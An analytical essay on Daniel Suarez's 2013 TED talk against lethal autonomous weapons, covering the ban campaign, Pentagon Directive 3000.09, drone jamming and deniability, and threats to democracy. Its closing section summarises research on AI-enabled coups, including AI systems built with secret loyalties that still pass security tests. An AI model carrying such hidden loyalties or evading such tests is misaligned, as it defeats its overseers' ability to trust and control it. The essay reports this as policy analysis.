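# Daniel Suarez's TED talk "The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot"

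## The talk, its author and the debate in 2013

The American novelist Daniel Suarez gave the talk "The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot" in June 2013 at TED's TEDGlobal conference in Edinburgh. He warned that armed drones would soon choose and attack human targets without a person approving the shot, and that such weapons would endanger democracy. He called on states to ban them by treaty. A coalition of non-governmental organisations had opened a campaign for a ban that April, and governments had held their first debate on the subject at the United Nations at the end of May.

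### From software to *Kill Decision*

In a discussion that TED (2013) filmed just after the talk, Suarez (born 1964) said he had designed software for nearly 20 years. He self-published his first novel, *Daemon*, in 2006 under his own name spelled backwards. Dutton reissued it in 2009 and published a sequel, *Freedom™*, in 2010. *Kill Decision* came out in July 2012. Suarez's synopsis explains the title as a military term for permission to use lethal force.

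The heroine of that book, Linda McKinney, studies weaver ants. Someone has stolen her software models of ant colonies to run swarms of killing machines. A special-operations soldier known as Odin saves her from a drone attack, and the two try to find out who is behind the swarm. The plotters want an American warship destroyed so that the government will fund the companies that build the drones.

Suarez told Wakefield (2012), in *'Drone warfare is coming'*, that he became interested in drones after watching a hobby quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors. It made him think of a bee among flowers, able to slip into places normally out of bounds. He began reading and found that a drone could be small and cheap and still dangerous in war. This led him to "lethal autonomy", his term for a machine's ability to select and kill human targets without a person deciding. The interview took place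 ten months before the TED talk and already contains much of it, including the worry about power in few hands and the proposal that the public should be able to look up every drone nearby.

### The argument in brief

Suarez gave the talk no later than 11 June 2013, when Siegel (2013) shared TED's report of it with robotics readers in *How about we *not* make killer robots*. The recording runs 13 minutes and 20 seconds, according to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*.

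Suarez first argued that weapons needing hardly any people might concentrate power in a few hands, because mass armies had once obliged rulers to share power with the people who served in them. He then said that once a country flies remotely piloted drones, three pressures push it to let the machines choose their targets. The drones send back more video than people can watch, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and an attacker gains from sending a weapon that nobody can trace. He called the likely result "anonymous war". He also warned that the data citizens of rich countries leave behind would help a government or a criminal gang find the organisers of a movement and kill them early. He asked for an international ban on developing and deploying "killer robots", and for a system of factory-set identity codes and public tracking to guard against the misuse of civilian drones.

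### What a human in the loop does

Suarez excluded from his complaint remotely piloted drones such as the American Predator and Reaper, which most of his audience would have heard of. These drones have no crew aboard, but a human operator, often on another continent, decides whether to fire. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is the common definition, though states have never agreed on one.

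Much of the debate turns on where the person stands in relation to "the loop", meaning the sequence from spotting a target to firing at it. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report it wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, distinguished three arrangements:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon can attack only on a person's command.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it.
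- With the human *out of* the loop, the weapon does both without any human input.

The middle arrangement is the hardest to classify. C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, gives its operator about half a second to veto a shot, and Human Rights Watch quoted the robotics writer Peter W. Singer's view that few operators will challenge the machine in that time. The organisation therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was too limited to matter. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took the same view in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He pointed out that a robot may process data in nanoseconds and that its supervisor may have no practical access to that data.

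Suarez gave the example of a pair of sentry guns in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. He told the audience that a person still approved each shot, but by choice, since the guns could work without one. Published reports support him on at least one South Korean model, the SGR-1. Its heat and motion sensors detect people up to two miles away by day, and soldiers at a command centre then decide whether to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher. Human Rights Watch cited an engineering journal's report that the SGR-1 also has an automatic mode, and Heyns listed the same feature.

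Whether any autonomous weapon existed in 2013 depended on the definition. Heyns wrote that nobody had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy, but he listed Israel's Harpy, a weapon already in use that finds and destroys radar transmitters without human guidance after launch. The Harpy seems to meet the common definition of an autonomous weapon. It falls outside Suarez's "lethal autonomy" because it targets radars, while Suarez was discussing machines that single out people.

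### The humanitarian case and Arkin's answer

Seven organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York in October 2012, a month before *Losing Humanity* appeared. The coalition went public in London on 23 April 2013. Its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using these weapons. Several of the nine groups on its steering committee had helped to win the treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and they meant to use the same approach again.

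Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva on 30 May. States had never before discussed the matter in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Twenty states spoke, including the United States, Russia and China, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* records. Heyns asked for less than the campaign did, calling on each state to suspend testing, production and use until governments had agreed on a framework.

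Both documents rely heavily on the rule of distinction, the duty under the laws of war to tell fighters from civilians. A frightened civilian and a threatening combatant can look alike, and Human Rights Watch argued that a soldier tells them apart by understanding their intentions, which a robot could not do. Heyns added that existing sensors were inadequate, that a programmer would have to turn phrases such as "direct participation in hostilities" into code, and that the machine would have to recognise a soldier who was wounded or surrendering. The rule of proportionality, which weighs expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, seemed even harder to automate, because lawyers apply it by asking what a reasonable commander would have judged.

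Human Rights Watch held that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet the legal standards. Heyns was more cautious. He thought that a robot limited to returning fire on a traditional battlefield might meet them, but that a robot that had to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not.

Accountability was the next difficulty. If an autonomous weapon killed unlawfully, a court could try to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer responsible, but Human Rights Watch found none of them a satisfactory defendant. Commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it in advance and did nothing. A commander who cannot understand the robot's programming may not meet that test. Victims who sued the manufacturer would have to do so from another country, often without enough money. Heyns listed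 possible remedies, such as assigning responsibility before deployment, or recording every lethal use and reviewing the footage, so the gap was serious but not clearly permanent. If none of the remedies worked, he wrote, the weapon would be unlawful for that reason alone.

Heyns gave most weight to an objection based on human dignity, which applies however well the machines perform. He asked whether letting robots decide whom to kill, including enemy soldiers, would be inherently wrong even if the robots obeyed the laws of war and saved lives overall. In his view, a human being somewhere has to make that decision and bear the moral burden of each death, which machines cannot do because they "lack morality and mortality". He also recorded the counter-argument that if the robots would save lives, rejecting them could itself be a failure to protect life.

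The roboticist Ronald Arkin had been working on that possibility for years. In a 2009 book he proposed an "ethical governor", a component meant to keep a military robot's use of force within the laws of war. Arkin's side of the debate compared robots with real soldiers, who do not always behave well. Heyns collected supporting arguments from several writers. Robots would not kill out of revenge or panic, and they would not rape. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a combatant or a civilian may shoot first to survive, but a robot could move closer and fire only after being fired at. If robots proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians, commanders might even have a duty to use them.

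Tom Malinowski, then Washington director of Human Rights Watch, replied that machines able to kill on their own would almost certainly arrive before anyone had worked out how to give them something like a conscience, and that an unscrupulous government could simply turn it off. He imagined Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, with drones that fired on any gathering of more than five people and never refused an order.

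Nobody could settle the technical part of this dispute in 2013. Some of the experts Human Rights Watch consulted put fully autonomous weapons 20 to 30 years away, so neither side could measure how they performed, and any claim about what a robot could never do would become weaker as the technology improved. Suarez's argument depended less on the technology's limits. He could have accepted everything Arkin argued, because a government that wanted to kill its critics would want a weapon that reliably finds the right person. Malinowski's Assad example comes closest to this concern, which was Suarez's main point but only a supporting one for the campaign.

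### Suarez's place in the campaign, and the reception

In the discussion after the talk, a translator from Slovenia asked Suarez whether he was alone in his fight. He said he had talked to people at Human Rights Watch, and he named Article 36, a British group that works on the harm weapons cause, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers. The latter two sat on the campaign's steering committee. He told TED's panel that he was not directly affiliated with any of the groups but strongly sympathised with their aims. Mines Action Canada, another member of the committee, also described him as a supporter of the campaign, not a member. It recommended the talk and called the effect on democracy and the prospect of anonymous warfare interesting arguments for a ban. Neither is among the four main concerns in the campaign's launch statement.

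Press coverage was brief. *Could Drones Make the Decision to Kill on Their Own?*, a post on Scientific American's blog network, opened with the *Terminator* films and described Suarez as considering autonomous weapons virtually inevitable. That is a stronger claim than he made in the talk, which ends with a plea to keep such weapons fictional.

Tim Malbon, a founder of the design company Made by Many, wrote from the audience that he had just seen "one of the scariest talks *ever*". He thought some of it was a far-fetched, hackneyed story about robots that malfunction and turn on people, but he found the arguments hard to dismiss. The robots in the talk, however, do what their owners want. Malbon also reported that Suarez gave humanity ten years before it was too late, but that figure does not appear in the transcripts of the talk or the discussion. *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a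 robot* (Suarez, 2013) has at least 1,973,929 views on its TED page.

Campaigners feared reactions like Malbon's. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, studied how science fiction affected their work. Her *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on in-depth interviews with leading advocates and her observation of campaign events. She had already set out her main conclusions in *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an article for general readers in Good Authority. When the robot arms control committee first asked disarmament groups for help, they refused because they expected people to dismiss the issue as science fiction. Journalists had been illustrating military robots with film references since at least 2007. The campaign eventually adopted the label "killer robots" because it could not escape the phrase, then kept to terms such as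 "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" when it dealt with governments. At the UN's first expert meeting on the weapons, in Geneva in May 2014, the speakers who brought up science fiction were defenders of the technology who wanted to paint the campaign as "hype", the word Arkin used.

Carpenter also reported a national survey from May 2013, a month before the talk, that asked Americans about autonomous weapons. Half of the respondents first answered questions about films, including *The Terminator*. Neither having seen the film nor having just been reminded of it made a significant difference to support for the weapons. Most opponents gave moral reasons, including the chance that someone would use the weapons tyrannically. Carpenter and Young later concluded that such films may shape the ideas of devoted fans but have no measurable effect on everyone else. These results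 concern films, not a novelist's talk, but they give little reason to think that a frightening story alone moves public opinion on autonomous weapons.

There is no evidence that the talk influenced policy. The UN debate had begun before Suarez spoke. In November 2013 the 117 states that belonged to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty body in Geneva, agreed to hold the expert meeting of May 2014. In the passage leading up to that decision, Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* mentions the campaign's launch and Heyns's report but not Suarez. Carpenter's bibliography doesn't list him either, although she was writing about science fiction and this campaign.

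## Why people might lose the decision to kill

Suarez bases his argument about drones on a premise he drew from the Korean sentry guns, that human approval is "not a technological requirement. It's a choice." If machines can already fire without permission, people will keep the kill decision only as long as they see a reason to, and he expected events to weaken that reason.

### The Korean sentry guns

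Suarez did not name the guns, and he had given different locations a year earlier, when he told Wakefield that one system was between the Koreas and the other on the border of the Gaza Strip. Although Human Rights Watch and Heyns both reported that the SGR-1 had an automatic mode, a spokesman for its manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, said in 2010 that the gun could keep watch automatically but could not fire automatically at what it detected.

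Another South Korean gun is better evidence for Suarez's argument. The Super aEgis II, a turret with a heavy machine gun, can pick out a person more than two kilometres away in the dark. Its makers told the journalist Simon Parkin, for a 2015 BBC Future article, that the original version could fire by itself. Customers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company made the operator enter a password before the gun would shoot.

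That is a choice in Suarez's sense, although these buyers chose to leave the decision with a person. The premise also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A gun that fires at any person in a strip of land closed to everyone has an easy task. Telling a soldier from a farmer is far harder, and in 2013 a human may still have been technologically necessary for that.

### What Directive 3000.09 required

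Suarez said the US Department of Defense had issued a directive in November 2012 "requiring a human being be present in all lethal decisions". He said this had "temporarily effectively banned" autonomous weapons in the American military, and he wanted the rule made permanent.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, contained no such requirement. Designers had to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive's policy provisions did not define which levels were appropriate. An officer who studied the situation and then released a weapon that found its own targets might have satisfied the rule.

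What the directive did create was a review process with exemptions. Three kinds of weapon could go through ordinary procurement:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a human operator has selected;
- autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attack under human supervision, as long as they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as electronic attack, against equipment.

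A weapon meant to pick out and kill people by itself was not on the list. Its developers needed the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary could waive every requirement except the legal review for urgent military need.

Others described American policy much as Suarez did. Human Rights Watch (2012), in an article published the day after the directive's date, wrote that the Pentagon still required a "man in the loop". The article also quoted a 2011 Pentagon road map for ground weapons whose "ultimate goal" was full autonomy. War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence policy, later listed the supposed prohibition among the myths about autonomy, since the directive does not forbid any type of autonomous weapon.

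In practice Suarez was closer to the truth. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or any such weapon had received a waiver. The word "temporarily" was also fair, because the directive would have lapsed in November 2022 unless the department renewed or replaced it.

The department issued a new version in January 2023. CNAS (2023), a Washington defence think tank, pointed out that the sentence about human judgment had not changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguities of 2012 and had left the way open for more development of autonomous weapons. According to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026), the new version kept the waiver and the senior review, with a slightly different set of officials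 conducting the review. Under a later law, summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the defence secretary must tell Congress of any waiver, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

The policy came up for revision again in 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked what would protect them if the department shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. An official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that a human is "always in the loop", though the directive has never required that. The deadline passed in early September, and published reports do not make clear whether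 the Pentagon met it.

Congress might give Suarez a version of the permanence he asked for by writing the review process into law, though without a ban. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would do this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets. It also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

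### Too much video

Rules of this kind hold only as long as the people who wrote them want them to, and Suarez thought the volume of drone video would weaken them first. American drones, he said, recorded 71 hours of video in 2004 and 300,000 hours in 2011, more than people could review. Two Pentagon programmes, Gorgon Stare and Argus, would soon put up to 65 "independently operated camera eyes" on each aircraft. Software would have to search the video, and "drones will tell humans what to look at".

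The figure for 2011 is plausible. Christopher Drew reported in the New York Times in January 2010 that Air Force drones had collected about 24 years' worth of video over Iraq and Afghanistan during 2009, or roughly 210,000 hours. The figure for 2004 can't cover the whole fleet. A Predator can stay in the air for about a day, so three or four flights would have produced 71 hours, and the Air Force was flying Predators over Iraq throughout that year. The amount of video did grow greatly, but not four-thousandfold in seven years. The 2004 figure may cover only one category of footage.

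The 65 views also come from a real plan. Drew mentioned that the Air Force hoped to film in as many as 65 directions from one drone. Argus, a sensor built for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, could provide that many views. It combined hundreds of small imaging chips into one picture of 1.8 billion pixels, in which users could open at least 65 video windows. The windows showed parts of that picture rather than feeds from 65 cameras, but an analyst would have had just as much to watch.

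The Pentagon responded much as Suarez had predicted. In April 2017 Deputy Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven, whose first job was to find objects automatically in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The team used images labelled by people to train software to mark 38 classes of object in new footage. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, which puts detections from drones, satellites and other sensors on one map and lets staff pass a target to the unit that will strike it.

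Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that an American army corps using the system could use about 20 people to do targeting work that had occupied more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that such software had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. She said a person checked every step that involved AI. By May 2025 the system had more than 20,000 active users.

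Sorting pictures is not firing a weapon, and Suarez did not explain how one would lead to the other. An army that has too much video can automate the search and still have people decide whether to fire. A mediocre detector is useful for searching because an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but it would kill people by mistake if it were connected to a missile. Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, and that Maven's score fell below 30 per cent in snow.

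People's control over the decision may still weaken, because the person who approves a strike judges what the system has put forward. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives an example from before such software. He was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts showed that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

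Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat. His story also suggests that human approval alone is not a reliable safeguard. When every input agrees, the person has little left to judge, and a staff of 20 doing the work of 2,000 will have less time to look for evidence that contradicts those inputs.

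### Jamming

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives commands by radio. An enemy can cut this link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, and the drone will then turn back, crash or carry on by itself. Suarez expected designers to make drones carry on, by giving them an objective and letting them "react to new circumstances without human guidance".

Suarez's example was the RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth drone that came down in Iran in December 2011. He attributed the loss to GPS spoofing, in which an attacker broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals so that the aircraft miscalculates its position. This claim came from an Iranian engineer who spoke anonymously to the Christian Science Monitor that month. The engineer said Iranian specialists had jammed the control link, which put the drone on autopilot, and then fed it false coordinates until it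 landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas showed in 2012 that spoofing could take over a small helicopter drone, but his target used the open civilian GPS signal, and the American military has an encrypted one. The Iranian account is possible but unproven, and Suarez told it as fact.

The engineer's account would not help Suarez's argument much even if it were true. The Sentinel was an unarmed spy plane, and according to the engineer, the Iranians could steer it because it flew itself once it lost its communications link. The remedy is better navigation, which doesn't require a machine that chooses whom to kill. The Pentagon had also addressed lost links on armed drones by the time Suarez spoke. Its 2012 directive says that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft must not select new targets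 when it loses communications, even if that means losing the chance to fire.

Ukraine and Russia have found that drawback much harder to accept. Both armies fly small explosive drones into vehicles, trenches and individual soldiers, and pilots often lose the signal in the last few hundred metres because it is jammed or the drone drops behind terrain. Engineers on both sides responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and a chip on the drone follows that patch of the camera image, steering the drone into the target even if the link fails.

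Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. The manufacturer Auterion agreed that year to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, so the kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred of them.

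With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target, so the weapon would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a more autonomous weapon, Russia's V2U attack drone, which reportedly selects and attacks targets without an operator, even where jamming makes radio control impossible. Ukrainian military intelligence examined the V2U in 2025 and reported that it carried a commercial Nvidia computing module for recognising targets.

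Drones can also avoid jamming if they are controlled by cable, an option Suarez did not consider. Since 2024 both armies have flown drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, commonly for 10 to 20 kilometres. The fibre carries video and commands, so radio noise has no effect and the pilot keeps control until impact. The spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and it can lead the enemy back to the launch site. Fibre also does little for long-range strikes or swarms, and it cannot span the distances of the Indo-Pacific. War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming critical for the United States because it may have to fight there without reliable communications.

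Of the pressures Suarez describes, jamming is the best supported by evidence. It has already led to drones taking over from their pilots in the last seconds of an attack, and it seems to have led to the V2U drone choosing its own targets as well.

### Deniability and anonymous war

Suarez called plausible deniability the most powerful incentive to let weapons make the decision. Defenders can trace a radio link to a drone's operator, but there is no link to trace if the drone ignores outside signals and sends few of its own. He also expected spies to steal successful designs and contract manufacturers to copy them, so the wreckage would not identify the sender either.

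Suarez told Wakefield in 2012 that a suicide bomber cost the sponsor between $10,000 and $50,000 in payments to the family, and might be captured and talk. A good programmable quadcopter cost between $500 and $800, he said, and investigators would learn little from its ordinary electronic parts.

He then described "anonymous war", in which a state does not know who attacked it. States deter attacks partly by threatening to retaliate, but they cannot retaliate against an unknown enemy. If attackers no longer had to fear retaliation, he argued, the advantage would shift from defence to offence, and small nations, criminal organisations, companies and even rich individuals could realistically use force.

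Suarez's argument about deniability has a weak point, because a silent drone does not need lethal autonomy. Someone can type in the coordinates of a building, launch the drone and switch off the radio. The drone will arrive without a traceable link, and a person will have chosen the target. Machine selection is useful only when the victim is moving or the sender does not know where to find them, so deniability is only sometimes a reason to give up the decision to kill.

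The attack on Saudi Arabia's oil installations at Abqaiq and Khurais on 14 September 2019 tested the rest of the argument. Drones and cruise missiles briefly halted about half of the kingdom's oil output. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility, and Iran denied involvement. Saudi officials displayed the wreckage within days. UN experts on Yemen concluded that the Houthis were unlikely to have launched the attack, since the weapons had come from the north and probably lacked the range to reach the sites from Yemen. The UN secretary-general reported in June 2020 that the cruise missiles, or parts of them, were of Iranian origin.

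Investigators could therefore tell a good deal about who had made the weapons and rule out some places they might have come from, but the launch site remained in dispute. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran anyway, and neither responded with an air strike. Fear of a wider war more likely explains this than doubt about who was responsible, so deterrence can fail even when investigators largely establish who carried out an attack.

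The attempt to assassinate Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, fits Suarez's scenario better. On 7 November 2021, drones carrying explosives attacked his home in Baghdad and wounded several of his guards. Suspicion fell on Iran-backed militias, but no group claimed the attack and the Iraqi government never publicly proved who sent the drones. Nothing suggests that the drones chose their own target, since a prime minister's address is easy to find.

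Wreckage matters less for identifying the attacker in open war. Russia renamed the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 the Geran-2 and later built it in its own factory, which is the kind of copying Suarez foresaw, but it was clear in Ukraine that Russia was launching them. Anonymity seems to help with single attacks by parties that share several enemies, and it would be difficult to maintain over a campaign with a political demand.

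### What weapons select for themselves in 2026

The first well-known claim that a drone hunted people without an operator comes from Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Tripoli government forces had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the drones as able to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had done so or that anyone had died as a result.

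The V2U is the stronger case because Tan describes selecting and attacking targets without an operator as how the drone works, not just as an optional setting. Much of the detail comes from Ukraine, which is at war with the country that makes the drone. Recovered hardware also shows only what a drone can do. Establishing whether a person picked the target on a particular flight would require logs that armies do not publish, and there is no reliable public count of people killed by weapons that attacked them without a human order.

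The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In that dispute, human approval was a matter of choice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the department use them in fully autonomous weapons because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered such systems too unreliable. He allowed that autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence. The Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March.

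Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in quantity while "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less on each attack than the enemy spends on stopping it. Remotely piloted drones could do this too, but each needs a pilot and a working link to that pilot.

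## How autonomous weapons might weaken democracy

Suarez thought lethal autonomy would do political harm "far from the battlefield". He believed that the tools people use to settle conflicts shape their society, and that weapons that need very few people could reverse "a five-century trend toward democracy".

### From armour to robots

Suarez gives a brief history, less than a minute long in Amara's transcript, starting with armour and castles in 1400. They were expensive to build and maintain, but their owners could dominate everyone else, so feudal power stayed at the top. Gunpowder and cannon made armour and castles obsolete. The number of fighters now mattered more than their quality, so armies grew, and the nation-state arose to organise and supply them. Leaders who had to rely on more of their people began to share power with them, and representative government took shape.

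The argument depends on its last step, in which rulers concede power because they need fighters. Suarez had made this point more directly to Wakefield in 2012, saying that war should require "buy-in" from people who choose to follow, and that a state that could fight with robots alone would fight secret wars without witnesses.

American policy in Libya was an earlier, milder example. In June 2011 the Obama administration argued that it could continue its part in the air campaign without approval from Congress because the operation did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution. Its reasons included the absence of American ground troops and the low risk of American casualties. Most of the aircraft had pilots aboard, so political consent can matter less long before weapons become autonomous.

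### The historical record

The idea that fighters gain political rights is about 2,400 years old. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) traces it to an anonymous Athenian text, whose author thought it fair for poor men to hold office because they rowed the city's warships.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave the idea its modern form in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His "military participation ratio" is the share of a population that a state uses for war. He expected inequality to fall as the ratio rose, because rulers need the goodwill of the people they arm. He expected it to rise when a well-equipped minority could easily suppress everyone else. Suarez's examples of knights and robots both fit this theory.

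Andreski was less hopeful about mass armies, however. He treated participation and obedience separately, and a state can conscript millions of people while keeping them under strict command. According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he expected modern military organisation to make states larger and more concentrated, and societies more stratified.

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly explained the concessions as the result of bargaining. He argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that rulers preparing for war needed men, money and supplies, that their subjects resisted, and that the settlements sometimes included rights and representative assemblies. The result depended on who held the resources. Dutch merchants could demand a great deal in return for their money, whereas Russia's tsars relied on landlords who controlled serfs. The political science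 blog Duck of Minerva notes that Tilly's thesis has suffered because people turned a claim about particular places and periods into a universal law. Suarez comes close to doing the same. Tilly's account also leaves citizens with some leverage in a robotic war, because the government still needs somebody to pay for the robots.

Onorato and colleagues tested what made armies large. They collected figures for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and compared the years in which those powers were at war.

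| Century | Average size of armed forces | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew in the gunpowder centuries, but the share of people serving in them barely changed. That share jumped after 1859, when France first made significant military use of railways. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because it could carry little food and would soon have stripped the surrounding land. Onorato and colleagues found no comparable jump after the French Revolution of 1789.

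Gunpowder armies also served absolute monarchs. France conscripted men at times from 1636, and Louis XIV built the largest army in Europe without summoning the Estates-General, the kingdom's representative assembly. Sweden, Prussia and Russia also had conscription before 1789. The well-off could usually avoid service until late in the nineteenth century, so even a large army did not make a king depend on every class. If mass armies helped to produce democracy, they did so over little more than one century rather than five.

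Some evidence supports that shorter history. Several countries adopted universal suffrage around the First World War. Onorato and colleagues also found that democracies mobilised a little over one percentage point more of their people, but they were asking whether political rights help a state raise an army, and the link could run in either direction. Alesina, Reich and Riboni, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argue that elites who needed conscripts provided public goods and took less for themselves, both of which a ruler can do without holding an election.

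The period after mass armies shrank is harder for Suarez to explain. Onorato and colleagues found that mobilisation after 1970 fell back to about its level before the railways, which they attribute partly to precision weapons. The United States ended its draft in 1973. If democracy depended on mass armies, it should then have weakened, but over the next two decades dictatorships fell across southern Europe, Latin America and eastern Europe.

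Drones have not made large armies unnecessary so far. Ukraine uses millions of them, yet President Volodymyr Zelensky put its forces at 880,000 people in January 2025, and the country had lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024. Autonomy may replace pilots sooner than it replaces infantry in the trenches.

### Soldiers who can refuse

A narrower version of the argument survives these objections. Even a small professional army is made up of people who can disobey. In August 1991 officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusal does not always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese leadership found other commanders who obeyed.

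*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a government cannot antagonise its police and soldiers too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automating those forces would weaken this check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise says that one limit on traditional weapons is that their operators may refuse unethical orders. Neither argument depends on a mass army or a five-century trend, so they are a better foundation for Suarez's warning.

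Suarez soon extended the claim beyond weapons. In *Why drones make us nervous*, an essay TED published that November, Suarez (2013) called drones only the visible part of an "automation revolution". The larger part was "narrow AI", software built for one well-defined kind of task, which already traded shares and managed power grids. Such software is easy to copy and "mindlessly obedient", so one or two people can control a million hijacked computers. He thought societies that rejected automation would lose out to those that used it, but that careless adoption risked domination "by the very few". He wanted social structures that would resist this but did not describe any.

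Others have since developed the military part of Suarez's argument. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard warned that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take control of the government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies the idea to AI more capable than humans. Military and political leaders could replace their personnel with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then need no human supporters for a coup. The heads of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into AI systems, such as military robots that still pass security tests. Forethought thinks a single person might take power this way, even in an established democracy.

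The summary of this work, *AI-enabled coups*, includes the leaders of frontier AI projects among the likely plotters, along with generals and presidents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have privileged access to the firm's next model.

These scenarios assume far better machines than Suarez did. The narrow software he described could fire a weapon but could not repair it, plan a campaign or run a ministry, so a ruler with an army of such robots would still need many people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects that a dictator could use loyal drones and robots to suppress uprisings, but it also warns that insiders, foreign hackers or the manufacturer might take the machines over. Nobody has yet attempted a coup with autonomous weapons, so the claim that they could weaken democracy is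 inferred from what human soldiers have done.

### Finding the organisers

The second political danger Suarez describes involves personal data. He showed the audience a link-analysis map, a diagram of who communicates with whom, and pointed out the people at its hubs. A marketer would send these people free samples, but a repressive government might kill them, leaving the others without cohesion or organisation.

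The sociologist Kieran Healy published an example in the same month, using the American Revolution. He took the membership lists of seven Boston organisations and made a table with a row for each of about 250 people and a column for each organisation, entering 1 for a member and 0 for anyone else. Multiplying that table by a copy of itself with the rows and columns swapped gives the number of organisations that each pair of people shared. Healy treated these shared memberships as links in a network and calculated how often each person lay on the shortest path between two others. Paul Revere ranked highest, although the data included nothing anyone had said.

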